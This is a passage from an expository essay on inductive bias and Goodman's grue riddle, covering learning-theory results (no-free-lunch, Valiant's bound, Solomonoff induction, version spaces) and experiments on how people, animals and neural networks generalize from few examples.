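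A user who gives examples also relies on shared practice. When the designers of a DSL include an operation for finding capital letters, they build in one of their own habits of projection, which helps the user because she shares it. Only the user of such a system avoids language. Still, the DSL contains far fewer of these habits than English does, and its designers can list every operation they included.

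## Mathematical results on what a set of examples leaves open

Mathematics can show how much a set of examples leaves for a learner's bias to decide, wherever that bias comes from. Suppose a machine has to learn a rule that takes four yes-or-no inputs and returns a yes or a no. The inputs can combine in $2^4=16$ ways, and a rule gives one of two answers for each combination, so there are $2^{16}=65{,}536$ possible rules (called Boolean functions). If a user labels ten of the sixteen combinations, $2^6=64$ rules fit those labels, because each of the other six combinations could still have either answer. For any one of those six, 32 of the remaining rules return yes and 32 return no.

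An eleventh label cuts the number of rules to 32, but these again split evenly on each of the five remaining combinations. A pattern in the labels does not change this. If all ten labels match the first input, exactly one of the 64 rules also matches it in every unseen case, but counting the rules gives no reason to prefer it to the other 63. The user can single out one rule only by labelling all sixteen combinations, which leaves none for the machine to work out.

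### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned this kind of count into general results about machine learning, the no-free-lunch theorems. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a person who predicts, on each of three mornings, whether her oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are eight possible histories of the three mornings. A prediction method specifies a guess for each of the seven records she might have on waking (one empty record, two for a single day and four for two days), so there are $2^7=128$ methods. Every method is right on all three days in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three and wrong on all three days in the remaining one. This holds both for a method that predicts more of the same and for one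 that always predicts a change.

The version for labelled examples concerns any algorithm $A$ and any set of examples $S$ that omits at least one input. If every possible rule $f$ is equally probable, then

$$\mathbb{E}_f\,[\text{error of } A \text{ on inputs outside } S]=\tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is what a coin toss would achieve. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. That would include cross-validation, a standard technique that picks whichever method best predicts examples held back from training, and a perverse version that picks the worst.

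This conclusion depends heavily on the uniform average. If all 65,536 rules are equally probable, the answers for different combinations are independent, so ten of them carry no information about an eleventh. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that one can therefore read the uniform distribution as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible, which nobody has to assume about spreadsheets or emeralds.

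Even without the uniform average, a learner needs a bias. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, considers learners that see an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guess each digit before it appears. Any method eventually stops making mistakes on only countably many sequences, meaning that they could be put in a numbered list. It keeps making mistakes on the rest, which are uncountable. For every method, there are also sequences on which it fails and another method succeeds.

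The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the basic construction in 1963. For any prediction method, there is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the method guesses, so the method is wrong every time. If a computer can carry out the method, it can also generate this sequence, so some other method would predict the sequence perfectly.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that any procedure leading straight from data to conclusions must have a bias, but they deny that this leaves all algorithms equally unjustified. Many standard algorithms, they argue, take both data and a model, which is a set of rules the user has chosen to consider. It is reasonable to ask only that the algorithm do as well as possible relative to that model. Learning theorists can prove such guarantees for an algorithm that picks the rule in the model with the fewest errors on the examples, but they have no such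 proof for one that picks the rule with the most errors.

FlashFill fits this description well, because its search procedure is largely generic and the DSL acts as the model. So the reply justifies the search but not the DSL, which its designers have to justify from their knowledge of the tasks. In a system for chemists, that could be knowledge of chemistry.

### How many examples a limited set of rules needs

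Once someone has limited the rules, a theorem that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proved in 1984 gives a sufficient number of examples. Aaronson explains it in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. The learner considers a finite set $H$ of rules, one of which is right. The examples are independent random draws from some distribution over inputs, and later inputs come from the same distribution. The user chooses an error rate $\varepsilon$ that she can tolerate and a probability $\delta$ of failure that she can accept. If the number of examples $m$ satisfies

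$$m\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in $H$ that fits all the examples is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and fits all $m$ with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are at most $|H|$ such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all $m$ examples is below $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ proves the bound.

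For a set of $2^{20}$ rules, about a million, with $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, $\ln|H|\approx 13.86$ and $\ln 20\approx 3.00$. Twenty times their sum is about 337.2, so 338 examples are enough. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of $|H|$, doubling the number of rules adds only about 14 examples. For the $10^{50}$ programs in Le and colleagues' estimate, the formula gives 2,363 examples.

FlashFill's users usually supply one or two examples. Even for a choice between just two rules, the formula gives 74 examples, because it allows for the two rules differing on little more than 5% of inputs. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer examples are often enough. But the number of rules in a system's language can't by itself explain regular success with two examples, so such a system must also rank the rules well.

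The theorem extends to infinite sets of rules if one replaces the number of rules with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. This measure does not penalize grue-like rules. Consider the set of rules that, for each $k$, give initials in the ordinary order before row $k$ and reversed from row $k$ on, and treat "ordinary" and "reversed" as the two answers. The set is infinite, but no rule in it can reverse row 5 and keep row 9 in the ordinary order, so no pair of rows can show all four patterns. The VC dimension is therefore 1, the lowest possible for any set containing two rules that disagree.

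In this theory, simplicity is a property of sets of rules, not of individual rules. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, bases a qualified defence of simplicity on this, since simpler sets come with better guarantees. But the guarantees only cover how well a rule does relative to the best one in the same set. Someone who shrinks the set too far may exclude every good rule, and she can rely only on prior knowledge to decide where to stop.

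The assumption that examples are drawn at random matters most for Goodman's riddle. Suppose the spreadsheet has 100,000 rows. If the user fills in rows chosen at random from the whole sheet, a reversal after row 1,000 is wrong on about 99% of them, and her first few examples will almost certainly expose it. But people tend to fill in the top of a column. If her examples all come from the first 1,000 rows, the reversal makes no mistakes on the distribution she sampled, so it counts as a good rule by the theorem's standard. Random sampling doesn't guarantee a perfect rule either. A reversal after row 96,000 is wrong on only 4% of the sheet, within the 5% she agreed to tolerate.

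Sampling more widely can't solve the emerald problem, because any emerald examined today is examined before *t*. Aaronson calls the assumption of a single distribution the most serious drawback of Valiant's model. He says the model describes a student who prepares for an exam with last year's questions, but not an Einstein who predicts phenomena unlike any observed before.

### Preferring the shorter rule

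Another way to supply a bias is to consider every rule that a computer could follow and give more weight to the shorter ones. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed this in 1964. His approach uses a universal machine $U$, a computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule $r$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ produce it:

$$K(r)=\min\{\text{length}(p) : U(p)=r\}.$$

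The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), gives each rule the prior weight $2^{-K(r)}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. He describes this as combining Occam's razor, which favours simple hypotheses, with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits.

In the initials example, a program for the reversal after row 1,000 contains everything the ordinary program needs and must also specify the number 1,000. Since $\log_2 1000$ is about 10, this adds roughly 10 bits and reduces the weight to about a thousandth. The true penalty is probably larger, because the program also needs an instruction to test the row and reverse the letters, and a way to mark where the number ends. Hutter's general upper limit for specifying a number $n$ is about $\log_2 n+2\log_2\log n$ bits, which allows up to seven more bits here.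 The user's examples fit both rules, so they don't change the ratio of the weights, and the ordinary rule's weight remains much larger.

Even though there is a reversal for every row, all the single reversals together have less weight than the ordinary rule, because the sum of $2^{-K(n)}$ over all whole numbers is at most 1. If the instruction to test and reverse takes 10 bits by itself, their combined weight is at most roughly a thousandth of the ordinary rule's.

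So a preference for short programs seems to deal with grue-like rules without requiring any information about people. It helps much less with ordinary ambiguity. "First letter of each word" and "all capital letters" are both short, and which is shorter depends on the operations the programming language includes.

That dependence affects grue-like rules too. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares a "natural" universal machine with a "gruesome" one. A string of zeros has a shorter program than ten zeros followed by ones on the natural machine, but a longer one on the gruesome machine, because the two machines have different basic operations. The table shows the same comparison for initials, assuming that a built-in operation takes 5 bits and that reversing its output after row 1,000 takes 15 more.

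| | Ordinary initials built in | Switched initials built in |
|---|---|---|
| Program for ordinary initials | 5 bits | 20 bits |
| Program for initials switched after row 1,000 | 20 bits | 5 bits |
| Prior odds, ordinary to switched | 32,768 to 1 | 1 to 32,768 |

This is Goodman's green and grue table with program lengths added. In the second language, a learner that prefers shorter programs will confidently choose the reversal. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato tried to use error ranges to find a reason outside language for rejecting such a vocabulary.

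### The invariance theorem and short data

Defenders of simplicity priors rely on the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines $P$ and $Q$ there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_P(x)-K_Q(x)|\le c\quad\text{for every } x.$$

This is because a programmer can write an interpreter that lets $P$ run programs written for $Q$. Putting the interpreter in front of any program for $Q$ turns it into a program for $P$ and adds a fixed number of bits. The same works in the other direction, and $c$ is the larger of the two numbers. The length of each of the two initials rules in the table differs by 15 bits between the languages.

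The constant is the same for every $x$, but it may be large. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* treats a constant of 100 as reasonable, and "maybe even $2^{30}$". A difference of 100 bits changes the ratio of two priors by a factor of about $10^{30}$, which would far outweigh the 10 to 20 bits that count against the reversal.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains when the theorem helps. For two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as the sequences get longer. But once a particular sequence is given, one can choose two machines that make the difference as large as one likes. A user who has typed "AL" and "AT" is in the second situation. Her outputs total four capital letters, which take about 19 bits to write down, so the choice of language can easily matter more than her examples.

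With enough data, the predictions of different Solomonoff priors converge, so the choice between them stops mattering. For the reversal, though, convergence depends on seeing correct answers after row 1,000. A learner that started with the gruesome language would fill in row 1,001 wrongly and need a correction. Hutter's 2007 paper shows that the number of substantial errors grows at most in proportion to the complexity of the true rule, so a bad language adds only a limited number of them. This is reassuring if the learner receives the right answer after every prediction, but a spreadsheet user who doesn't check the results gives the machine no such feedback.

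No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so a real system has to approximate it. Neth shows that computable approximations do not always converge with one another. An appeal to convergence therefore defends only the exact prior, which no machine can run, because the general guarantee does not hold for approximations.

Sterkenburg adds that any learning program would count as an approximation to Solomonoff's method for some choice of universal machine, so advice to approximate the method doesn't help designers choose a program. He uses a version of Putnam's construction to show that no computable learner can succeed on every computable sequence. He thinks designers would do better to examine their learner's bias.

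### Replies from Hutter and Aaronson

Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, lists the grue problem among the difficulties he thinks Solomonoff's theory overcomes. He concedes that which hypothesis is simpler depends on the vocabulary, and he refers to the 2007 paper for the arguments. In the same article he calls identifying "natural" universal machines the most important open problem in the area, and probably the hardest. A solution would give a reason to choose the left-hand column of the table over the right-hand one. Until somebody finds one, his claim about grue holds only for people who already agree on the machine.

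Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) admit in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that for a short sequence and any finite continuation, one can choose a machine that predicts that continuation. As a practical remedy, they suggest putting what the learner already knows in front of the new data, up to the whole of scientific knowledge if necessary. The choice of machine then makes little difference to most predictions.

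For a domain-restricted AI, the contents of that prefix matter most. A record of chemistry experiments would help the machine reject "conducts well until 2030" while giving it little information about people. To also settle whether Beethoven's initials include the "v", the prefix would have to contain examples of how people write names.

Aaronson distinguishes how fast the length of a hypothesis grows as learning problems get larger from the fixed effect of vocabulary on that length. A scientist whose language has "grue" and "bleen" but not "green" might need descriptions ten times as long. If her language lets her define "green" once and reuse the word, only the definition adds length. Either way, the choice of language doesn't change whether the length grows polynomially or exponentially, unless one language can't express something that the other can. So Aaronson calls grue a "small-*n*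 effect", which matters less as problems grow, though he doesn't claim to solve the riddle.

He grants that the choice of vocabulary could still matter for predicting the colour of emeralds. It matters at least as much in programming by example, which appeals to users because they need to supply very little data. A research system that processes millions of measurements is much closer to the case he has in mind.

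### Learning the bias from other tasks

A designer might hope to avoid choosing the bias by letting the machine learn it from other tasks in the same field. Goodman suggested something similar in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Suppose someone has emptied several bags of marbles from a stack and found that some held only black marbles and others only white. She then draws one black marble from a new bag. One marble would normally tell her little, but after the earlier bags she can reasonably expect the rest to be black. She has learned that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour. Goodman called this an overhypothesis, a generalization about which generalizations hold.

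Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned this example into a statistical model. One quantity, $\beta$, is the share of black marbles across all bags, and another, $\alpha$, describes how mixed the individual bags are. A low $\alpha$ means that each bag is nearly uniform. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is also black is

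$$\frac{1+\alpha\beta}{1+\alpha}.$$

With $\beta=\tfrac12$, this is about 95% if $\alpha=0.1$ and about 55% if $\alpha=10$. The learner estimates $\alpha$ from the bags it has already seen, so earlier bags determine how far it generalizes from a single marble in a new bag. Kemp and colleagues used the same kind of model to explain how children could learn that objects with the same name usually have the same shape.

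A chemistry system could learn from earlier tasks that the date of a measurement hardly ever affects a metal's properties. If the date had made no difference in a thousand of those tasks, the system could give date-dependent rules very little weight in the next one. The evidence would come from instruments and contain almost nothing about people.

The system would still need a bias to start with. Kemp and colleagues chose colour as the property to track and bags as the groups, and specified a prior for $\alpha$. They say that some overhypotheses must be innate. The grue problem also arises for overhypotheses, because a thousand past tasks fit "dates never matter" and "dates never matter until 2030" equally well. Goodman recognized that overhypotheses have to be projectible too. Still, the designer can replace many specific biases with one very general bias, which is easier to inspect.

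How much the machine learns about people depends on who set the earlier tasks. It learns about metals from measurements of metals, but a thousand requests from chemists would also teach it what chemists tend to ask for, which would help it decide between conductivity and a column of the periodic table. The same would be true, to a greater degree, of requests from spreadsheet users.

### Answering only where the rules agree

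A learner could also decline to choose among the rules that fit the examples. Tom Mitchell, an American computer scientist, developed this idea in the late 1970s. He called the set of all such rules the "version space", which is like FlashFill's $V$. A cautious learner answers only when every rule in the set gives the same output. Such a learner never answers wrongly if its language contains the right rule and the examples are correct.

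Such a learner needs a limited language to be useful. If all 65,536 Boolean functions are available, the 64 that fit the examples split evenly on every unseen case, so the learner never classifies a new one. Mitchell made this point in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980).

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, asked how often a learner of this kind has to abstain. In their framework it must either give an accurate answer or return "I don't know", in which case it may receive the correct answer. Inputs can arrive in any order, even one chosen to make learning difficult, so the guarantee does not depend on random sampling. When the answers contain no errors, a simple strategy abstains at most $|H|-1$ times, because every correct answer to a disputed case eliminates at least one rule. For the set of $2^{20}$ rules this allows up to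 1,048,575 abstentions, compared with the 338 random examples that Valiant's theorem requires. The bound is much larger because it does not assume random sampling, although for many sets of rules the actual number of abstentions is far lower.

Grue-like rules can make the learner abstain so often that it is no longer useful. Suppose it considers the rule for ordinary initials and, for each row, a rule that reverses the initials from that row onward. If it receives the rows in order, then at row 3 the reversal that starts there disagrees with the other rules, so the learner abstains and the user types the answer. The same thing happens at row 4 and at every row after it, and the user ends up writing every set of initials herself. If she fills in the last row first, that one answer eliminates all these reversals, but a rule that reverses only rows 500 to 600 would still survive. The practical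 solution is to leave such rules out or let the learner ignore them when they have little weight, and either choice reintroduces a bias.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch of MIRI took up the same problem for more powerful systems and called it inductive ambiguity identification. They wanted a system to detect when its training data leave the classification of a new case badly underdetermined, and to alert its operators. Such a system would flag almost every case as ambiguous if its hypothesis space were very wide. If the space left out the correct rule, the hypotheses that fit the data could all agree on a wrong classification.

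Abstaining can still reduce the amount of human information in the prior. A learner that is unsure about Beethoven can query the user, whose choice between two outputs gives it at most one bit about that question. The designer doesn't have to work out people's habits with names in advance, but the user has to answer more questions.

### What kind of bias the theorems require

These results firmly support step 2 of the grue objection, since a learner that generalizes beyond its examples must have a bias. They do not show that the bias must be human. Reversing every rule's answer for all cases after *t*, in any set of yes-or-no rules, leaves the number of rules and the VC dimension unchanged, so the number of examples required by Valiant's theorem is also unchanged. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue", or human concepts to any others.

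Valiant's theorem depends on the right rule belonging to the set of candidate rules. Low-degree polynomials can meet this condition when the task is to predict the height of a falling stone, and choosing them doesn't require modeling a person. They would be useless for filling in a column of initials, where the right rule is whatever the user had in mind.

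## Experiments on how people generalize from a few examples

Psychologists can measure parts of the bias that users bring to a task. They show people a few examples of a new word or rule and record which other cases people think it covers.

### One dalmatian or three

If somebody points to a dalmatian and calls it a "fep", the word could mean dalmatians, dogs or animals. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) tested how adults resolve this ordinary kind of ambiguity. Twenty-two students at MIT and Stanford helped a puppet called Mr. Frog, who spoke a different language, find the objects he wanted. On each trial they saw photographs of one or three "feps" and picked out the other feps from 24 more photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles.

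Thirty-six children aged three and four then did the task with toys, and another 36 did a revised version that used terriers instead of dalmatians. In the revised version, the experimenter named the toy three times for children who saw only one example, so that they heard the word as often as children who saw three. The table shows how often the adults and the second group of children accepted each kind of match, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

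| | Other dalmatians (or terriers) | Other dogs | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, one dalmatian | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults, three dalmatians | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, one terrier | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, three terriers | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Three dalmatians rule out none of the meanings that one dalmatian leaves open. A learner that only eliminates hypotheses, like Mitchell's, would therefore treat the two cases alike. Xu and Tenenbaum explain the difference by assuming that the examples are a random sample of the things the word covers. If a hypothesis $h$ covers $\text{size}(h)$ objects, the probability of drawing $n$ particular examples from it is

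$$P(X\mid h)=\left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^n.$$

Suppose there are twice as many dogs as dalmatians, and a learner starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a new word means "dog" rather than "dalmatian". Seeing only dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant "dog", so each dalmatian halves the odds. After $n$ dalmatians they are $4\times(1/2)^n$, which is 2 to 1 for "dog" after one example and 2 to 1 for "dalmatian" after three.

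Like the learner with all 65,536 Boolean rules, Xu and Tenenbaum's model could not generalize if every possible set of objects started with the same probability, so it considers only the categories in a tree derived from the participants' own judgements. Each adult rated the similarity of 403 pairs of objects, and a clustering program turned the average ratings into nested groups. The model therefore needed data on what people find similar before it could predict how they would extend "fep". The adults rated the pairs after the word task and were told to attend to the same aspects of the objects as in that task, so the experiment can't show where their judgements of similarity come from.

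Some of the bias is probably learned. Given one example, adults extended the word to all dogs about twice as readily as children did, and Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have picked up a convention about how people use nouns. The samples are also too narrow to establish that the bias is universal, since all the adults were native English speakers and the children came from around Boston, mostly from white middle-class families.

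### Whether it matters who chose the examples

Spencer, Perone and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation for the dalmatian result. When three dalmatians appear side by side, people compare them and notice what they share, which could narrow the word's meaning without any reasoning about coincidences. To test this, the team showed the examples one at a time, for a second each. The effect disappeared and reversed slightly.

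Their experiments differed from the original in other ways, such as trial order. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, separated these differences in 12 experiments with 50 online participants each. They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two conditions in standard deviations. A positive value here means that people extended the word to the wider category, such as all dogs, more often after one example than after three.

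| | Examples together | Examples one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One-example trials first | 1.10 to 1.27 | 1.24 to 1.43 |
| Three-example trials first | −0.04 to 0.02 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

The effect was large whenever the one-example trials came first, even if the examples appeared one at a time, so side-by-side comparison can't be the main cause. Lewis and Frank think people who had already seen three dalmatians treated the next one as a fourth. This fits the results fairly well, but it doesn't explain why using a new word for the single dalmatian made no difference. They suggest that participants paid little attention to the words, and they call their explanation of the reversal "highly speculative".

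They also cite earlier experiments in which learners narrowed the meaning only when an informative teacher had chosen the examples, so this part of human generalization depends on an assumption about another person. In the initials task, both of the user's examples start with "A". The shared letter might be a clue that she wants to treat such names differently if she picked them from all over the column, but it means very little if she just filled in the top two rows. A machine can't distinguish these cases without some assumption about how its user picks examples, and some programming-by-example software does model how users pick them. Such an assumption is a very small amount of information about people.

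### The logical operations that people find simple

A preference for short programs does not specify which programming language to measure length in. In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and the psychologist Noah Goodman try to find out which language best describes human learning. They compare "red or square" with "red or square, but not both". The second rule is longer in a language whose basic operations are "and", "or" and "not", but the two are equally long in a language that also has a basic operation for "one or the other but not both". They recognize this as a version of the grue problem, and they use the rules that people find hard to learn as evidence about which operations are basic to human thought.

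In one experiment, 1,596 people recruited online tried to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. Each participant saw 25 sets of one to five shapes. For each set, they judged whether each shape was wudsy and then saw the correct answers, which stayed on the screen. The experiment used 108 different rules to define the word, from "circle" to "every other object with the same shape is blue". Participants were right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for guessing at the correct base rate.

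The researchers then built a Bayesian learner for each candidate language, with a prior that favours short rules, and fitted it to the answers people gave on one sequence of sets. They tested it on a second sequence that they had not used for fitting. Some of the results for rules without words like "every" and "exists" are given below.

| Model of the learner | Variation in people's answers that it explains |
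|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "if–then" and "if and only if" | 88% |
| Only "not both" (NAND) | 84% |
| The first language, with no preference for short rules | 77% |
| Similarity to earlier sets, with no rules | 55% |

A language built only from NAND can express every rule that the richer language can, but different rules are short in it. People's mistakes matched the richer language better. Piantadosi and colleagues could not distinguish the best four languages from one another, and they don't claim to have found the true one. For the remaining rules, the best language also included "there exists", "for all" and operations such as "at most one".

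The models had basic predicates for colour, shape and size, but none for a set's position in the sequence. They couldn't express a rule like "blue up to the tenth set, then green", yet the best of them predicted people's answers well. This is indirect evidence that people seldom consider grue-like rules in such a task. It is inconclusive because the researchers chose the rules by hand, and none depended on position.

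Participants also described what they thought "wudsy" meant. Those learning "the one tallest object" and those learning "one of the tallest, ties allowed" both wrote "tallest". The researchers take this as some evidence that participants weren't thinking of the rules in English. It also shows that a verbal instruction can leave open a question that examples settle, since a single set with a tie for tallest would distinguish the two rules.

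The best of these models has only 27 adjustable numbers, some of which describe memory and noise rather than logic. This matters for the grue objection because a designer could copy this part of the human bias into a machine without adding anything about what people want. The machine might not even need the bias, since a NAND learner can represent the same rules and would reach most of them with more examples. The experiment therefore shows which rules people find easy, but not which bias a machine must have.

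### Chains of learners

Another way to expose a bias is to let people learn from one another. Griffiths, Christian and Kalish, in *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, describe the method, in which one participant's answers become the examples for the next. The expected result follows from Bayes's rule. Suppose every learner has the same prior $P(h)$, sees data $d$ from the previous learner, and adopts each hypothesis with its posterior probability. If the previous learner's hypothesis $j$ already follows the prior, then the next learner adopts hypothesis $i$ with probability

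$$\sum_d P(i\mid d)\sum_j P(d\mid j)P(j)=\sum_d P(i\mid d)P(d)=P(i).$$

So a chain that starts at the prior stays there. Under fairly general conditions, a chain that starts anywhere else drifts towards the prior, and the first learner's examples eventually no longer affect the result.

In 2007 two of these three authors and a colleague reported testing this prediction on 288 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and adjusted a vertical bar to the height they thought went with it. During 50 training trials, the computer showed the correct height after each answer. The student then answered 50 test trials without feedback, and those answers became the training data for the next student, who did not know where the data came from. The students formed 32 chains of nine. A quarter of the chains began with a rule that paired longer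 horizontal bars with taller vertical ones, a quarter with the opposite rule, a quarter with a U-shaped curve and a quarter with random pairs.

Twenty-eight of the 32 chains ended with a rising straight line, on which longer goes with taller. Three ended with a falling one, and one did not settle. All eight chains that began with the rising line kept it, and 20 of the 24 that began with a different pattern changed to it, usually within a few generations.

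The U-shaped curve is relevant to grue-like rules because it reverses direction halfway along. The first student in each of those chains saw examples from both halves, which showed the reversal, but it still disappeared as the chains went on. People evidently have a strong preference for a steady rule when relating two lengths.

The researchers say that a prior recovered from a chain need not be innate, because people could have acquired it from other experience, and students have seen many rising lines by the time they reach university. The mathematical result depends on how learners choose among hypotheses. If they always pick the most probable one, the chain can settle on something other than the prior.

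### Category labels in children's induction

If names guide people's projections, then a machine that never learns a human language may lack something it needs to follow its users. Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, tested whether preschool children rely on an object's kind or on its appearance. In a typical problem, a child sees a tropical fish and learns that it breathes underwater, then sees a dolphin and learns that it pops out of the water to breathe. The experimenter then shows the child a shark that looks like the dolphin, calls it a fish, and asks how it breathes.

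Four-year-olds usually answered that the shark breathes like the other fish. Both preschoolers and college students chose by category more often than chance. The children mostly did the same when the experimenter used two different words for one kind, such as "rabbit" and "bunny", so they were not just matching sounds. In a later study, children often chose by category even when the experimenter gave no labels.

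In *Inductive generalization with familiar categories*, Godwin and Fisher (2015) describe a disagreement about how labels affect generalization. Gelman and Markman hold that even young children take a noun to mark a kind whose members share hidden properties. Vladimir Sloutsky and Anna Fisher argue instead that a label is one more perceptible feature, so sharing a name just makes two things seem more alike.

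Godwin and Fisher first tested 57 children aged three to five without labels, using 14 sets of pictures of familiar animals and artifacts. In each set, one picture matched the target in kind and another matched it in shape and colour. Contrary to the first account, the three-year-olds didn't ignore the lookalikes, but no age group preferred them, contrary to the second. In a second experiment, Godwin and Fisher added either nouns such as "bird" or descriptions such as "brown". The descriptions changed children's choices at every age, while the nouns had no effect on the three-year-olds. This favours the second account for the youngest children, since "brown" does not name a kind.

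None of these experiments shows how children would generalize without language. Godwin and Fisher chose the pictures because the children already knew the names of nearly everything in them, so a child could still use a label like "bird" by thinking it silently.

What children project also changes with what they know. In Gelman (1988), *The Development of Induction within Natural Kind and Artifact Categories*, 64 preschoolers and 64 second graders learned facts such as "this apple has pectin inside" and judged whether the same was true of other apples, a banana or a stereo. The preschoolers relied mainly on how alike the members of a category are. The older children extended facts more readily within natural kinds than within artifact categories, and sometimes overdid it. Gelman attributes much of this change to growing scientific knowledge, which fits Quine's account of how a person's sense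 of similarity matures.

### Monkeys, pigeons and songbirds

Comparing people with animals is a better test of what language contributes. J. David Smith, an American psychologist, and his colleagues have taught people, monkeys and pigeons the same categories, using patterns that vary in two features, such as the width and tilt of their stripes. In one version of the task, only one feature determines the category, so wide stripes belong to one group and narrow stripes to the other. In the other version, the boundary between the categories is diagonal, so the learner has to combine width and tilt in a way that is hard to put into words.

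The second task is the first with its boundary rotated. A learner that gave the two original axes no special status would find the tasks equally hard, and pigeons do learn both at about the same speed. People and rhesus monkeys learn much faster when the categories differ along only one of those axes. Monkeys share this human preference, so it doesn't require language, and it isn't necessary for learning categories, since pigeons learn them without it. Animals learn through long training with food rewards and people through instructions, so the meaningful comparison is between the two tasks within one species.

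Chains of learners reveal biases in animals too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning* lists a 2009 songbird experiment as an influential example. Zebra finches that grow up without a tutor sing abnormally. When young finches learned from one of these birds, and others then learned from them, the song came to resemble that of wild finches within a few generations. This suggests that finches have a strong bias when learning songs, and there is no reason to think people share it.

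Of the human biases described here, the ones about communication, such as treating three dalmatians as a hint about what a speaker means, are the most likely to be unique to people. The evidence for this is weak, because none of these experiments gave animals a comparable task.

None of these experiments taught anyone a predicate like "grue", so they do not directly measure how strongly people resist one. Pigeons can learn a rule that changes with time. In the mid-session reversal task, which the psychologist Thomas Zentall and others have studied, pecking one colour earns food for the first half of every session and pecking another colour earns it for the second half. After many sessions, pigeons start to switch before the halfway point and still make some of the old choices after it, which suggests that they are tracking how much of the session has passed. But these pigeons have been through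 the change many times, while the learner in Goodman's riddle has never seen what happens after *t*.

People also expect some regularities to end. Gelman notes that the colour of giraffes can be predicted far into the future, but in the 1920s, when cars were reliably black, their colour could be predicted only a few years ahead. A machine with a general preference for steady rules would be right about giraffes but would wrongly expect cars to stay black. To avoid that error, it would need some knowledge of fashion and manufacturing, which is knowledge about people.

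## Experiments on which rule a trained network learns

A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes them step by step to reduce the program's errors on examples. The designers choose the network's structure and training data, but they do not write down which rule it should adopt when several fit the examples. To find out which rule a network learns, they can train it on examples that fit two rules and then test it on cases where the rules give different answers.

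Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, state the design precisely. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be two rules that answer 0 or 1. Every training example $(x,y)$ satisfies $y=h_1(x)=h_2(x)$, and every test case satisfies $h_1(x)\neq h_2(x)$. If $f$ is the rule the network ends up following, its agreement with $h_1$ on the test set $D$ is

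$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=h_1(x)],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not. Each test answer matches exactly one of the rules, so the two scores add up to 1, and a score near one half shows no preference. For the initials task, one could train on names like Ada Lovelace and test on names like Ludwig van Beethoven.

The experimenter has to think of both rules beforehand, and they are usually rules a person might use. Most of these experiments therefore measure how networks resolve ordinary ambiguity. A network may have learned a rule nobody thought to test, as happened with programs that classify photographs.

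### Image features that people cannot see

Researchers long regarded adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that networks misclassify, as malfunctions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them exploit real regularities in photographs that networks use and people cannot see. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. If the label $y$ is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, a feature is useful when it correlates with the label, and robust when it still does so after the most damaging small change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

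$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting the label, so it does not favor using ears or a tail over a faint pattern of pixels that predicts the label equally well.

To test this, the team took a photograph, say of a dog, and altered its pixels slightly until a standard network classified it as something else, such as a cat. They then labelled the altered image "cat". To a person, every label in the resulting training set looks wrong. But a new network trained on this set classified unaltered photographs with good accuracy.

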